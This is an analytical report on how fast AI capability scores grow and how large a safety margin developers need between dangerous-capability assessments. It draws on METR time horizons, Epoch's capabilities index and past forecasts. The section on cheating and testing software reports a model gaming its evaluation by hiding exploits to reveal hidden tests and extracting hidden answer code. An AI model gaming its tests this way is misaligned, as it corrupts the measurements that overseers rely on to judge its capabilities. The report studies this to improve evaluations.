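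A developer that used the old tasks in one assessment and the new ones in the next could mistake GPT-5's 55% increase for real growth. Real growth of that size would take about two months at an 89-day doubling time and about four months at 197 days. Rerunning the earlier model on the new tasks avoids this error. METR could do this for only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available, so a developer should make sure it can still run the models it has previously assessed.

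In November 2026, METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where success required judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A doubling time measured on automatically checked tasks may therefore be a fair guide to hacking ability, since an exploit either works or fails, but a poor guide for a threshold about automating research, which also involves choosing what to work on.

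### Cheating and testing software

Scoring rules can change a benchmark result more than months of progress do. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same software. In some tasks, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Depending on how METR scored these runs, the model's time horizon ranged from about 11 hours to over 270. That roughly 25-fold difference equals 4.6 doublings, or more than a year of growth even at the 89-day rate.

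Counting a run with cheating as a failure gives the lower horizons. That is reasonable for a measure of software engineering, because the model did not do the work. It can be the wrong choice for a cyber threshold, because a model that breaks into the testing system to read the answers has shown some of the ability that the threshold is about. The developer should examine such runs separately and apply the same scoring rule to the old and new models.

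The software around a model also affects its score. When METR moved from its old testing system to a new one, using its original tasks on both, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 to 6.0. The apparent growth from GPT-4o to Sonnet 4.5 was therefore 13x on the old system and 27x on the new one. Two of the five models compared, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher on the old system in statistical terms, which METR took as evidence that they were sensitive to the surrounding software. On the revised tasks, three models, including those two, had nearly the same horizons on both systems. Even so, shifts like these are a reason to estimate growth by fitting a trend through many models rather than comparing two.

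ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve, is an extreme case. In March 2026, the best score by a frontier model was 0.5%. Less than six months later, by early September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7%. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra got this score with the benchmark's neutral software and reached 99.9% with a special version that other developers could not use.

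No developer could have derived an allowance from the March result, because the benchmark was new and every model scored near zero, which left no trend to extrapolate. Percentages also make the later rise look more abrupt than it was. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, scored Claude Opus 5 at 30% in late July. In log-odds, scores rose by 1.1 units a month over the roughly four months from 0.5% to 30%, and by about 1.0 a month over the six weeks from 30% to 62.7%. Three scores from different companies' models don't establish a trend, and ARC-AGI-3 scores are not simple success rates. Still, September's score would have surprised a developer working in log-odds much less than one working in percentage points.

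The two scores for Astra also show why level and growth need different measurements. To estimate growth, a developer should test successive models with the same software. To judge how close a model is to a threshold, it should use the best software that an attacker could obtain. If the 62.7% measured a dangerous capability, a developer that took it as the model's current level would greatly overestimate the model's distance from the threshold, and no realistic allowance for growth would make up the difference.

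### Which errors make the allowance too small

Some errors change every model's time horizon without changing the growth rate. METR thinks its human times are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about each task than someone who does similar work every day. If every human time is twice what it should be, every horizon is also doubled, but the ratio between two models' horizons is still correct.

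*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A 10% change in the 89-day doubling time would put six-month growth between 3.7x and 4.9x. The horizons themselves were less certain, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That error cancels if the developer defines its threshold on METR's tasks, but if the threshold is in hours of real expert work, the error uses up 1.2 doublings of the safety buffer, or three and a half months of growth at the 89-day rate.

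Errors that increase with task length change the measured growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks. If they did, the long tasks look shorter than they should, which lowers the horizons of the newest models most and makes the allowance too small. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 and estimated the rest, and wrong estimates could make growth look faster or slower than it is.

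Missing models can also flatten a trend. METR warns readers not to treat its series as a complete record of the most capable models. A copy of its page from August 2026 had no horizon for GPT-5.5, one of the two models that broke AISI's trend. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 with five chosen tasks. Unreleased models that companies use internally are also absent, and thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a recent speed-up is visible only when they are included. A developer can avoid this gap for its own models by charting every internal version it has tested.

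Other errors make the allowance too large. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's task descriptions are public, that only 14 tasks in the original suite took people between about 1.5 and 3.5 hours, and that companies could train on similar problems. Horizons would then rise faster than general ability. However, most tasks of that length involve cybersecurity or machine learning, so training on similar problems might also make a model better at hacking, in which case some of the measured growth would be real for a cyber threshold.

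Naam has a broader objection. Using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's work, he estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from the ECI and METR's data are 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predicted. The 16-minute estimate includes his own upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and everyday work at an AI company is messier than a benchmark.

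If dangerous tasks resemble that everyday work, an allowance of 4.2x for six months is larger than necessary. But some cyberattacks are more like AISI's tasks than a researcher's everyday work, because an attacker can choose a target that suits the model and see at once whether an exploit has worked. Naam's figures are therefore a weaker reason to reduce the allowance for a cyber threshold than for thresholds that depend on long, loosely defined projects.

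## From a noisy trend to an allowance

An allowance equal to average growth, such as the roughly 7 ECI points expected over six months, will be too small about half the time if gains fall evenly around the average. A safer allowance adds a margin for unusually fast growth, which can be roughly estimated from the variation in past gains.

### The allowance formula

Suppose a developer has measured m past gains in capability, each over one assessment interval. It can treat each gain as

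gain = μ + shock

Here μ is the true average gain, and the shock is a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation K. The developer knows neither μ nor K, so it estimates them from the average ḡ and standard deviation s of its past gains.

The developer's forecast for the next gain is ḡ, which can be wrong for two reasons. Past shocks may not have cancelled out, which leaves an error in ḡ with variance K²/m. The next gain will also have a shock of its own, with variance K². If the shocks are independent, the variances add up to K²(1 + 1/m), and the growth allowance is

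A = ḡ + q × s × √(1 + 1/m)

The multiplier q rises with p, the probability that growth stays within the allowance. Because s is an estimate, q comes from Student's t distribution, which gives extreme results more weight than the normal curve, especially with few past gains. For p = 95%, q is 6.31 with two past gains, 2.35 with four and 1.83 with ten, and it would fall to 1.64 with unlimited data.

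Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a general version of this formula to forecast the costs of technologies such as solar panels and transistors. For growth over τ intervals, the allowance is

A = τ × ḡ + q × s × √(τ + τ²/m)

The first term under the root comes from new shocks adding up. The second grows faster because an error in the estimated average repeats in every interval.

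To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond estimated each technology's trend from five yearly changes, forecast its cost up to 20 years ahead, and repeated this from every possible starting year. This gave them 6,391 forecasts across 53 technologies. A version of the formula that allows for correlated shocks described the errors well.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production. The two kinds of forecast usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. By analogy, a developer that measures the interval between assessments in effective compute instead of months should not expect most of the scatter to disappear.

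### Predicting the next model

A confidence interval for average growth is too narrow for an allowance because it leaves out the next shock. It replaces √(1 + 1/m) in the formula with √(1/m), which shrinks towards zero as data accumulates. A prediction interval includes the next shock, so it never becomes narrower than the normal variation between gains.

Epoch AI calculates the confidence interval and the prediction interval for the ECI using a *bootstrap*, which repeats an analysis on many resampled versions of the data. It fits a trend line to the record-setting models in each of 500 versions. The middle 90% of the slopes gives the confidence interval for the growth rate. For the prediction interval, Epoch also adds the scatter of models around each line, using Student's t. For 12 November 2026, the trend is 168.0 points and the 90% prediction interval runs from 164.5 to 174.1. The upper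 end matters for an allowance, and a new record model has a 5% chance of scoring above it.

Epoch's method assumes that record models scatter independently around a straight line. Farmer and Lafond instead used a random walk, in which each shock permanently changes the level from which later growth starts. In Epoch's table, the record on 1 September 2026 was 162.5, about 2.7 points below the trend line. Under Epoch's assumption, the next record should be near the line, so the developer should expect about 2.7 points of catch-up on top of normal growth. Under a random walk, the developer should expect only normal growth from 162.5.

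The two assumptions also give different uncertainty over longer intervals. Around a fixed line, the scatter is as large next month as next year, and only the error from estimating the slope grows. In a random walk, the shocks accumulate and their spread grows with the square root of time, so it doubles when the interval is four times as long. For technology costs, Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially over short periods.

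The ECI's history is too short to show which assumption suits it better, so a developer should calculate both allowances. Epoch's upper limit for 1 January 2027 is 176.4. This is 13.9 points above the record at the start of July 2026, and that difference is the trend-line method's 95% allowance for those six months.

### A worked example with the ECI

For the random walk, the developer needs past gains over six-month intervals. These come from the record scores in Epoch's table, which uses data from 1 September 2026.

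| Date | Record holder | Score | Gain over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | |
| 1 March 2025 | o1 | 142.7 | 12.7 |
| 1 September 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 7.3 |
| 1 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 6.2 |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 6.3 |

The average gain is 8.12 points and the standard deviation is 3.08. With four gains there are three degrees of freedom, so q is 2.35 for a one-sided 95% bound:

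A = 8.12 + 2.35 × 3.08 × √1.25 ≈ 16.2 points

This is twice the average gain, or about 14 months of growth at Epoch's rate of 14 points a year. The upper 95% confidence bound on the average gain alone is 11.7 points, which is less than the frontier gained in the first of the four intervals.

The table omits Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September 2026. If the developer counts it at 165 points and takes the previous record from Epoch AI's June version of the table, the four gains are 12.7, 7.3, 5.9 and 9.1. The average rises to 8.8 and the allowance to 16.5. Including the model makes the last gain about 50% larger, but the allowance hardly changes because the gains are about equally spread out with or without it.

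With the gains in the table, the formula gives a 95% allowance of 9.5 points for three months, 16.2 for six and 28.8 for a year. Halving the interval reduces the allowance by about 40%, because average growth halves but the spread shrinks by less than half.

These figures assume that the shocks are independent and roughly normal, and that the next gain comes from the same distribution as the last four. Four observations are far too few to test these assumptions. The standard deviation is very uncertain. If the gains are normal, its 90% confidence interval is 1.9 to 9.0 points. The four gains are also weak evidence about rare jumps, because a jump that occurs in one interval out of 20 would be absent from four intervals 81% of the time.

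Other technologies offer a rough check on the spread. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the standard deviation of yearly changes in transistor prices was about half the average yearly improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale. For the ECI gains above, the same ratio is about a quarter. If AI progress were as uneven as transistor prices, the six-month allowance would be about 18 points. Farmer and Lafond also found that costs varied more in technologies that improved faster, so the ECI's steadiness may be partly due to averaging over many benchmarks, or to luck.

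### Record scores and uneven releases

The frontier is a running maximum, so it never falls, and a new model counts only if it beats every earlier one. A model is more likely to set a record if measurement error inflates its score. Claude Fable 5 took the record from GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points, although its 90% interval was more than 6 points wide. Epoch treats any increase in the central score as a new record and acknowledges that some changes of leader fall within the margin of error.

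A constant bias cancels when the developer subtracts one record from another, but the bias grows when more companies compete near the frontier. If errors are normally distributed, the highest-scoring of three equally capable models scores 0.85 standard deviations too high on average, and the highest-scoring of ten scores 1.54 too high. With an error the size of Fable 5's, going from three models to ten would add about 1.3 points of false growth. The real effect is probably smaller because benchmark errors affect many models in the same way.

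New records also arrive unevenly. Epoch found that GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, while the 17 models that led after it, up to June 2026, held the lead for a median of about seven weeks. Between September 2024 and September 2026, the record did not change in 11 of the 24 months and rose by more than 6 points in two others. Measuring gains over six months smooths out some of this variation, but the results depend heavily on when each interval begins.

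| First interval starts | Four six-month gains | Average | 95% allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2024 | 10.1, 8.0, 5.4, 8.6 | 8.0 | 13.2 |
| 1 May 2024 | 9.0, 10.4, 3.2, 11.4 | 8.5 | 18.2 |
| 1 June 2024 | 7.8, 10.4, 6.0, 8.7 | 8.2 | 13.1 |
| 1 July 2024 | 12.7, 4.8, 7.6, 7.4 | 8.1 | 16.8 |
| 1 August 2024 | 12.7, 4.8, 7.6, 7.4 | 8.1 | 16.8 |
| 1 September 2024 | 12.7, 7.3, 6.2, 6.3 | 8.1 | 16.2 |

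The average barely changes, but the allowance ranges from 13.1 to 18.2 points. Moving the start from 1 May to 1 June 2024 lowers it by 5 points, mostly because Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. With the later start, the release falls in the third interval instead of the fourth, which makes those two gains more equal. (In Epoch's June version of the scores, the gains from 1 June are 7.8, 10.5, 6.3 and 7.9, and the allowance is 12.7.)

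The choice of starting date is arbitrary, so a developer should average the results or use the highest one. The six allowances average 15.7 points. However, the six rows overlap almost completely, so together they still contain only about four half-years of evidence.

Epoch also revises past scores when it adds models and benchmarks. The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* that Epoch first gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 159. Epoch's September table gives 161.6, a rise equal to about two months of frontier growth. To calculate any gain, a developer should take the starting and final scores from the same version of the index, so that it doesn't count revisions as growth.

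### Resampling correlated gains

The bootstrap can also estimate the spread of six-month gains without assuming that they follow a normal curve. The simplest way is to draw six of the 24 monthly changes in the record at random, with replacement, add them up, and repeat thousands of times. The totals would have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points.

Drawing months one at a time assumes that each month's growth is independent of the last. But the two largest monthly rises, from OpenAI's o1-mini and o1, were each followed by two months without a new record. *Block resampling* preserves such patterns by drawing runs of consecutive months. With two three-month blocks per simulated half-year, the standard deviation falls to about 2.6 points.

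That lower figure is only as reliable as the pattern that the three-month blocks preserve. Two years contain only eight separate blocks, and the pauses after o1-mini and o1 may have been a coincidence. Longer blocks would preserve more of the pattern but leave even fewer to draw from. Resampling the four half-year gains directly would be worse, because no simulated gain could exceed the 12.7 points already observed.

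Shocks can also be positively correlated, so that one fast interval tends to precede another. Farmer and Lafond found good evidence of this in technology costs. In their model, part of each shock carries over into the next interval. If half of it carries over, their approximate formula with four past gains gives almost the same spread one interval ahead as it does for uncorrelated shocks, but the spread is about 15% wider two intervals ahead and 22% wider four ahead. The effect therefore matters mainly when a developer postpones an assessment. Farmer and Lafond warn that the approximation is less accurate with so few observations.

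### Breaks in the trend

All these calculations assume a stable growth rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports that ECI growth nearly doubled after April 2024, which is evidence against that assumption. The paper came out two years after the change.

For that report, Epoch tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability. It fitted each curve to early data, measured the error of its forecasts, then added one more observation and repeated this. The main test was accuracy over the following six months, the same length as many assessment intervals. On three of the measures, two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models, gave the most accurate forecasts. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, followed by growth two to three times as fast as before. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine an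 exact growth rate.

The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models had only five attempts to submit working code and could not use outside tools. Epoch suggests that reinforcement learning had not focused on such conditions, but Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models. The three measures that accelerated mostly covered mathematics and programming. Like METR's doubling times, they may therefore be a poor guide to capabilities that are hard to check automatically.

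Even the date of the break is uncertain. Epoch AI dated it to April 2024 for the ECI and October 2024 for METR's time horizons, while its September 2026 analysis split the data at September 2024, when the first reasoning models were released. Epoch checked that its ranking of curves did not depend on a few observations by removing single models or continuous blocks containing 10% of the data. A developer can run the same check on its allowance, and should be wary if removing one release changes the result by several points.

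A developer setting an allowance on 1 September 2024 would have had very little warning of the jump that followed. In Epoch's current table, the record had risen 0.3 points in one of the two preceding half-years and 3.5 in the other. With a multiplier from the normal curve, the 95% allowance would have been 6.4 points, but the record then rose 12.7. Student's t would have given an allowance of 19.2 points. That was large enough because Student's t makes the allowance extremely wide when there are only two past gains, not because it predicted the break.

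Using only data from after a break gives a more relevant average, but it also leaves the break out of the estimated spread. The period from March 2023 to September 2026 contains one clear break in about seven half-years. One event is not enough to estimate how often breaks happen, but if the true rate were near one in seven, a developer aiming for a 5% chance of error could not ignore them. The developer could calculate one allowance for steady growth and another for an interval with a break, then choose a value that gives a 5% chance of error overall.

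Another break may already be under way. Globaia, which runs a dashboard based on Epoch's data, puts the best score at 174, at the top of Epoch's prediction interval for mid-November 2026. If that is right, the frontier has already risen by 11.5 of the 16.2 points allowed between September and March. Some of that rise could come from revised scores, because Globaia gives GPT-4 a score of 122 and Epoch's September table gives it 126. But models have also improved. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2, which was out by 10 November, scored 69.9% on a coding benchmark, compared with 56.3% for Fable 5.1.

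### Choosing the exceedance probability

The *exceedance probability*, 1 − p, is the chance that growth in one interval exceeds the allowance. For a 95% allowance it is 5% per interval, but a developer that assesses its models every six months for five years has a 40% chance of seeing growth exceed the allowance at least once.

Growth beyond the allowance does not always cause an overshoot, because the model may have started well below the alert threshold. Suppose that a capability threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere between two successive test results. The chance that a model goes from below the alert threshold to above the capability threshold in one interval is then

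average excess growth / average growth

Excess growth is the amount by which growth exceeds the allowance, or zero if growth stays within it. The last column below shows the excess growth for the gains from 1 September 2024.

| Exceedance probability | Allowance, September start | Allowance, June start | Approximate chance of overshoot at a given threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.1 points | 8.2 points | 23% |
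| 10% | 13.8 | 11.6 | 5% |
| 5% | 16.2 | 13.1 | 3% |
| 1% | 23.7 | 17.5 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 43.3 | 29.2 | 0.2% |

An allowance equal to average growth would therefore lead to an overshoot at almost one threshold in four. Reducing the chance of an overshoot to 0.1% would require an allowance of 43.3 points, or about three years of growth. That figure depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution, because four observations provide no evidence about a one-in-a-thousand gain. A developer that needs so much certainty would do better to shorten the interval or limit the next training run.

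Structural codes set a target reliability, which limits how likely a structure is to fail during its life, and engineers derive design loads and strengths from it. AI developers could likewise set an acceptable chance of overshoot for each threshold and derive an allowance from it. They have far less data than engineers have on wind and snow, so they should not expect the same precision.

Another way to choose p is to compare the harm from an allowance that is too small with the harm from one that is too large. Suppose that each point of growth beyond the allowance does r times as much harm as each unnecessary point of allowance. The expected harm is lowest when p = r/(r + 1), which gives a 95% allowance if r is 19 and a 99% allowance if r is 99. Any choice of p therefore implies a judgment about how much worse it is for safeguards to come too late than too early.

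### When tests miss a crossing

The formula assumes that every assessment measures capability correctly. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* models tests that can miss capabilities. It places all dangers on a single scale and estimates an AI system's capability as the highest level that any test detects. It assumes that tests never detect an ability that isn't there, so errors always make the system look less dangerous than it is.

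Each level of danger has a sensitivity, k, the rate at which tests detect a model that has reached it. If k is the same at every level, the chance that tests miss a model whose capability is d units past a threshold is

chance of a miss = e^(−k × d)

The average underestimate settles at about 1/k. In one example, danger rises by 1 unit per time step on a scale of 0 to 10, and the threshold is 5. With high sensitivity, the tests detect the crossing after 0.5 steps on average. With a quarter of that sensitivity, they take 1.5 steps, and have just under a 10% chance of not detecting the crossing before danger reaches 10.

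The results are worse if the developer has few tests for dangers beyond the threshold. When sensitivity falls sharply above level 6, the weaker set of tests has a 40% chance of missing the crossing altogether. If the threshold is also above that level, the chance rises above 80%. Testing only for the most severe dangers also works badly, because the developer has little idea how close a model is to the threshold until the model has crossed it. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a developer should write tests for the levels its next model could reach as well as the level its current model has reached.

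In *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, Bova (2025) used METR's data to estimate how a limited testing budget delays detection. He assumed that time horizons double every seven months and simulated assessments every three months from 2025 to 2030. In METR's data, a task that takes a person twice as long typically costs about twice as much to run. Bova's ideal assessment includes tasks with success rates from 10% to 90%. When the budget is too small, the tester drops the hardest tasks first.

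He then compared two ways of deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold of 2²⁰ seconds of human work, or about 12 days. The first was to estimate the time horizon from an S-shaped curve, as METR does. This worked well even with large budget cuts, because the curve could be extrapolated from easier tasks to the missing harder ones. The second, a weighted score that gave more credit for harder tasks, worked well only with nearly the full budget. With less money, the score often reached the threshold late, or not at all during the simulated period.

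The simulation favours the S-shaped curve, because Bova used the same kind of curve to generate the results. He also gave every model's curve the same steepness, although he found that steepness varied considerably in the real data. If a model can do many short tasks but fails at long ones for a different reason, a curve fitted to the short tasks could be badly wrong. Seven-month doubling is much slower than METR's recent estimates. At the 89-day rate, horizons and the cost of each task of matching length would both grow 4.2x in six months, so a fixed testing budget would fall behind more quickly.

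Missed detections and slow results both require a larger safety buffer. If an assessment fails to detect that a model has passed the alert threshold, the model may keep improving until the next assessment, and the 95% allowance rises from 16.2 points for one interval to 28.8 for two. If an assessment starts on schedule but takes a month to finish while training continues, the developer should allow for seven months of growth, which raises the allowance to 18.4 points.

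## Past forecasts checked against results

Four half-yearly gains in the ECI are too few to show whether growth stays within a 95% allowance 95% of the time. Forecasts of other measures, made between late 2024 and early 2026, provide another check because many of the outcomes are now known.

### Forecasting agent benchmarks from release dates

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways to forecast the best score on a benchmark. Their two one-step methods fit an S-curve directly to models' release dates or training compute. Their four two-step methods first predict a general capability rating, z, and then convert it into a score with an S-curve. The first step is a straight line:

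z = c × date + d

The constants c and d are fitted to data, and training compute can replace the date. For z, Pimpale and colleagues used either the first combined score from principal component analysis or an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers. They fitted the straight line to frontier models only. They fitted the S-curve to every model, because they expected models with the same z to get the same score whether or not they were at the frontier.

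The back-test split 38 models into four groups by release date. Each method was fitted to the first group and used to forecast the second, then fitted to the first two and used to forecast the third, and so on. Across six general benchmarks, the root-mean-square error for frontier models was 8.2 percentage points for date plus combined score, 9.5 for date plus Elo, 12.5 for date alone, and 19.7 for compute plus Elo, the worst method. Some test periods lasted only two months, so errors over a six-month interval could well be larger.

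They then used date and Elo to forecast AI agents' scores on three tests in January 2026. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software problems, Cybench contains tasks from professional hacking competitions, and RE-Bench contains seven open-ended machine-learning problems, where a score of 1 matches human experts. One set of forecasts assumed simple software around the model, and the other assumed the best published software.

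| Benchmark | Forecast, simple software | Forecast, best public software | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | None | 1.13 |

The final column comes from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Forecasts for the best software, made about eleven months ahead, were 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. On RE-Bench, Pimpale and colleagues expected a score of 1 around December 2026, but a model passed it about a year earlier. They had warned that progress might be faster than they forecast because nearly all their data predated reasoning models.

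All three results have measurement problems. Epoch AI cites analyses that put the share of faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified at 5% to 10%. If 10% are faulty, a perfect model scores about 90%, so a forecast of 87% could be at most about 3 percentage points too low. If more than 13% are faulty, no model could reach 87% by solving the problems properly. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven problems. For Cybench, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, notes that Anthropic ran 39 of the 40 tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32. A score of 66% would have meant solving about 26, so the forecast missed by about six tasks.

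### A survey of forecasts for 2025

AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter on AI, asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most of the 421 respondents were early in their careers and expected very rapid progress over the following decades. The table compares their median forecasts with the results. The last column shows the actual gain divided by the forecast gain, measured in log-odds for the percentage scores and in points for RE-Bench.

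| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain / forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.5 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.9 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |

The five ratios average about 1.2, but progress was half as fast as the median forecast on one benchmark and almost twice as fast on another, Cybench. The six-month ECI allowance of 16.2 points is twice the average gain. Doubling the median forecast in the same way would just have covered the actual progress on Cybench.

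Respondents' forecasts were furthest off on the benchmark closest to a dangerous capability. Epoch AI identified two likely causes from their written reasons. Some respondents had not extrapolated the existing trend, and others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk levels, which is much closer to what we need to know to set a growth allowance. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity rising from low to medium, 65% for model autonomy doing the same, and 30% for chemical and biological risks rising from medium to high. All three happened. A model could reach the high level by giving anyone with basic training in a relevant field meaningfully better help with creating a threat, which resembles Anthropic's threshold. The rise to high doesn't show that the 30% forecast was bad,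 since events with that probability should happen three times in ten. The outcome also depended on how cautiously OpenAI classified its own models.

### Misses in both directions

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress, in April 2025. Its own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), found that the quantities it could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, the scenario had scores on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. The forecasters got 65% by averaging by category, while a simple average over the 15 individual predictions gives 75%. In a later update, the group put the pace at 70% to 90%.

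A panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert predictions, made the opposite error. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panellists forecast the longest 80% time horizon METR would measure by the end of 2026. The record at the time of the forecasts was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results at 3 hours 6 minutes.

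That result had already passed the public's median, and another 10% growth would reach the experts' median, with almost eight months of the year left. Naam's figure of about 4 hours for the same model would exceed all three. The full-year outcome depends on the record in December, which can't decrease unless METR revises its measurements. Without a revision, the forecasts can be too high by 24 minutes at most.

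Cotra also underestimated progress. In January 2026, when the longest 50% horizon was just under five hours, her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. She abandoned that forecast in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), after METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and guessed over 100 hours instead. METR's tasks were already too short to check that guess. She also forecast that the ECI would rise from 154 to 169 by the end of the year. Globaia's reading of 174 in mid-November would mean a rise of 20 points instead of 15, unless changes in the index's scale account for some of the difference.

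In August, Cotra scored ten forecasts about particular tasks in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. At that pace, models make six months of expected progress in 4 to 4.6 months. However, she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which also tend to be easier for AI.

### Growth rate, starting level and changes in the test

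A forecast can fail because growth was faster than expected, because the starting figure was wrong, or because the test changed. The survey's revenue question shows how to separate the first two. Respondents' median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion, 1.9 times as much. The survey had given a starting figure of $4.7 billion, partly based on data from August 2024, but the December figure was about $6.4 billion, 1.4 times as high. From there, revenue grew 4.8 times instead of the 3.4 times that the forecast implied, which is also 1.4 times as much. The low starting figure and the faster growth therefore each account for about half of the miss.

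Much of the panel's error on time horizons also came from the starting level. The experts' median forecast was a rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December, which implies a doubling time of about seven months, slower than even METR's trend since 2019. But the record doubled in 18 days because METR had added a much more capable model, not because AI improved that much in less than three weeks. Starting from 3.1 hours in May and keeping the experts' growth rate gives 6.6 hours by the end of the year, nearly twice their median forecast.

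The AI Futures Project erred in the other direction on the starting level, overestimating how much AI was already speeding up AI research in early 2025. Its revised estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the scenario, so its grading showed very slow progress on this measure. In a comment on the review, an AI Futures Project forecaster argued that the speed-up had grown significantly during the year. The group's published graph of its time-horizon forecast also contained an error. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the group's model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph.

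How much each kind of error matters depends on the length of the forecast. A reader's comment under *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective on one of Cotra's earlier models, which assumed that algorithms improved by 30% a year when the real rate was about 200%. Those rates compound to improvements of about 14x and 59,000x over ten years, but 1.14x and 1.73x over six months. The retrospective traces the error mainly to a single paper on an easier task, where progress was slower than at the frontier.

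A shorter assessment interval reduces the harm from a wrong growth rate but doesn't correct a wrong starting level. A developer that tests every month with poor software will still misjudge how far its model is from the threshold each time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with the simple software Pimpale and colleagues used, while apparently the same model scored 62.2% with another group's software. Pimpale and colleagues expected a score of 90% in March 2026 with the best software and in January 2028 with simple software, a gap of nearly two years.

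Changes in a test can make a forecast look more or less accurate than it was. In July 2025, the maintainers of OSWorld changed most of its tasks, so nobody can tell how much of the rise from 24.5% to 72.6% reflects better models. The FrontierMath forecast was nearly exact because a high starting score made up for a low forecast growth rate. The starting score of 24% came from OpenAI's tests of its o3 model, while the final score came from Epoch AI's tests, in which o3 had scored at most 18.7%. When both scores are taken from Epoch AI's tests, the gain was about 1.5 times the forecast gain.

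### Why a good average record is not enough

A growth allowance has to cover unusually fast growth, and a low average forecast error is poor evidence that it will. For example, a forecaster who is always 2 points off has the same average error as one who is exactly right 19 times out of 20 but 40 points too low the other time. If a developer adds an allowance of 5 points to each forecast, it will always have enough margin with the first forecaster. With the second, growth will exceed the allowance by 35 points once in every 20 intervals, or about once a decade with two assessments a year.

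Survey respondents could give an 80% interval for each answer, and on the five benchmarks between 70% and 87% of the intervals contained the result, with an average of 81%. The misses include results below the interval as well as above it, but the dangerous error is a result above it. An 80% interval with equal chances on each side should leave a 10% chance of a higher result. For Cybench, 30% of intervals missed, and most of them were probably too low, because the median forecast was 20 points below the result. All 130 valid Cybench intervals concern one score in one year, so they shouldn't be treated as a large sample.

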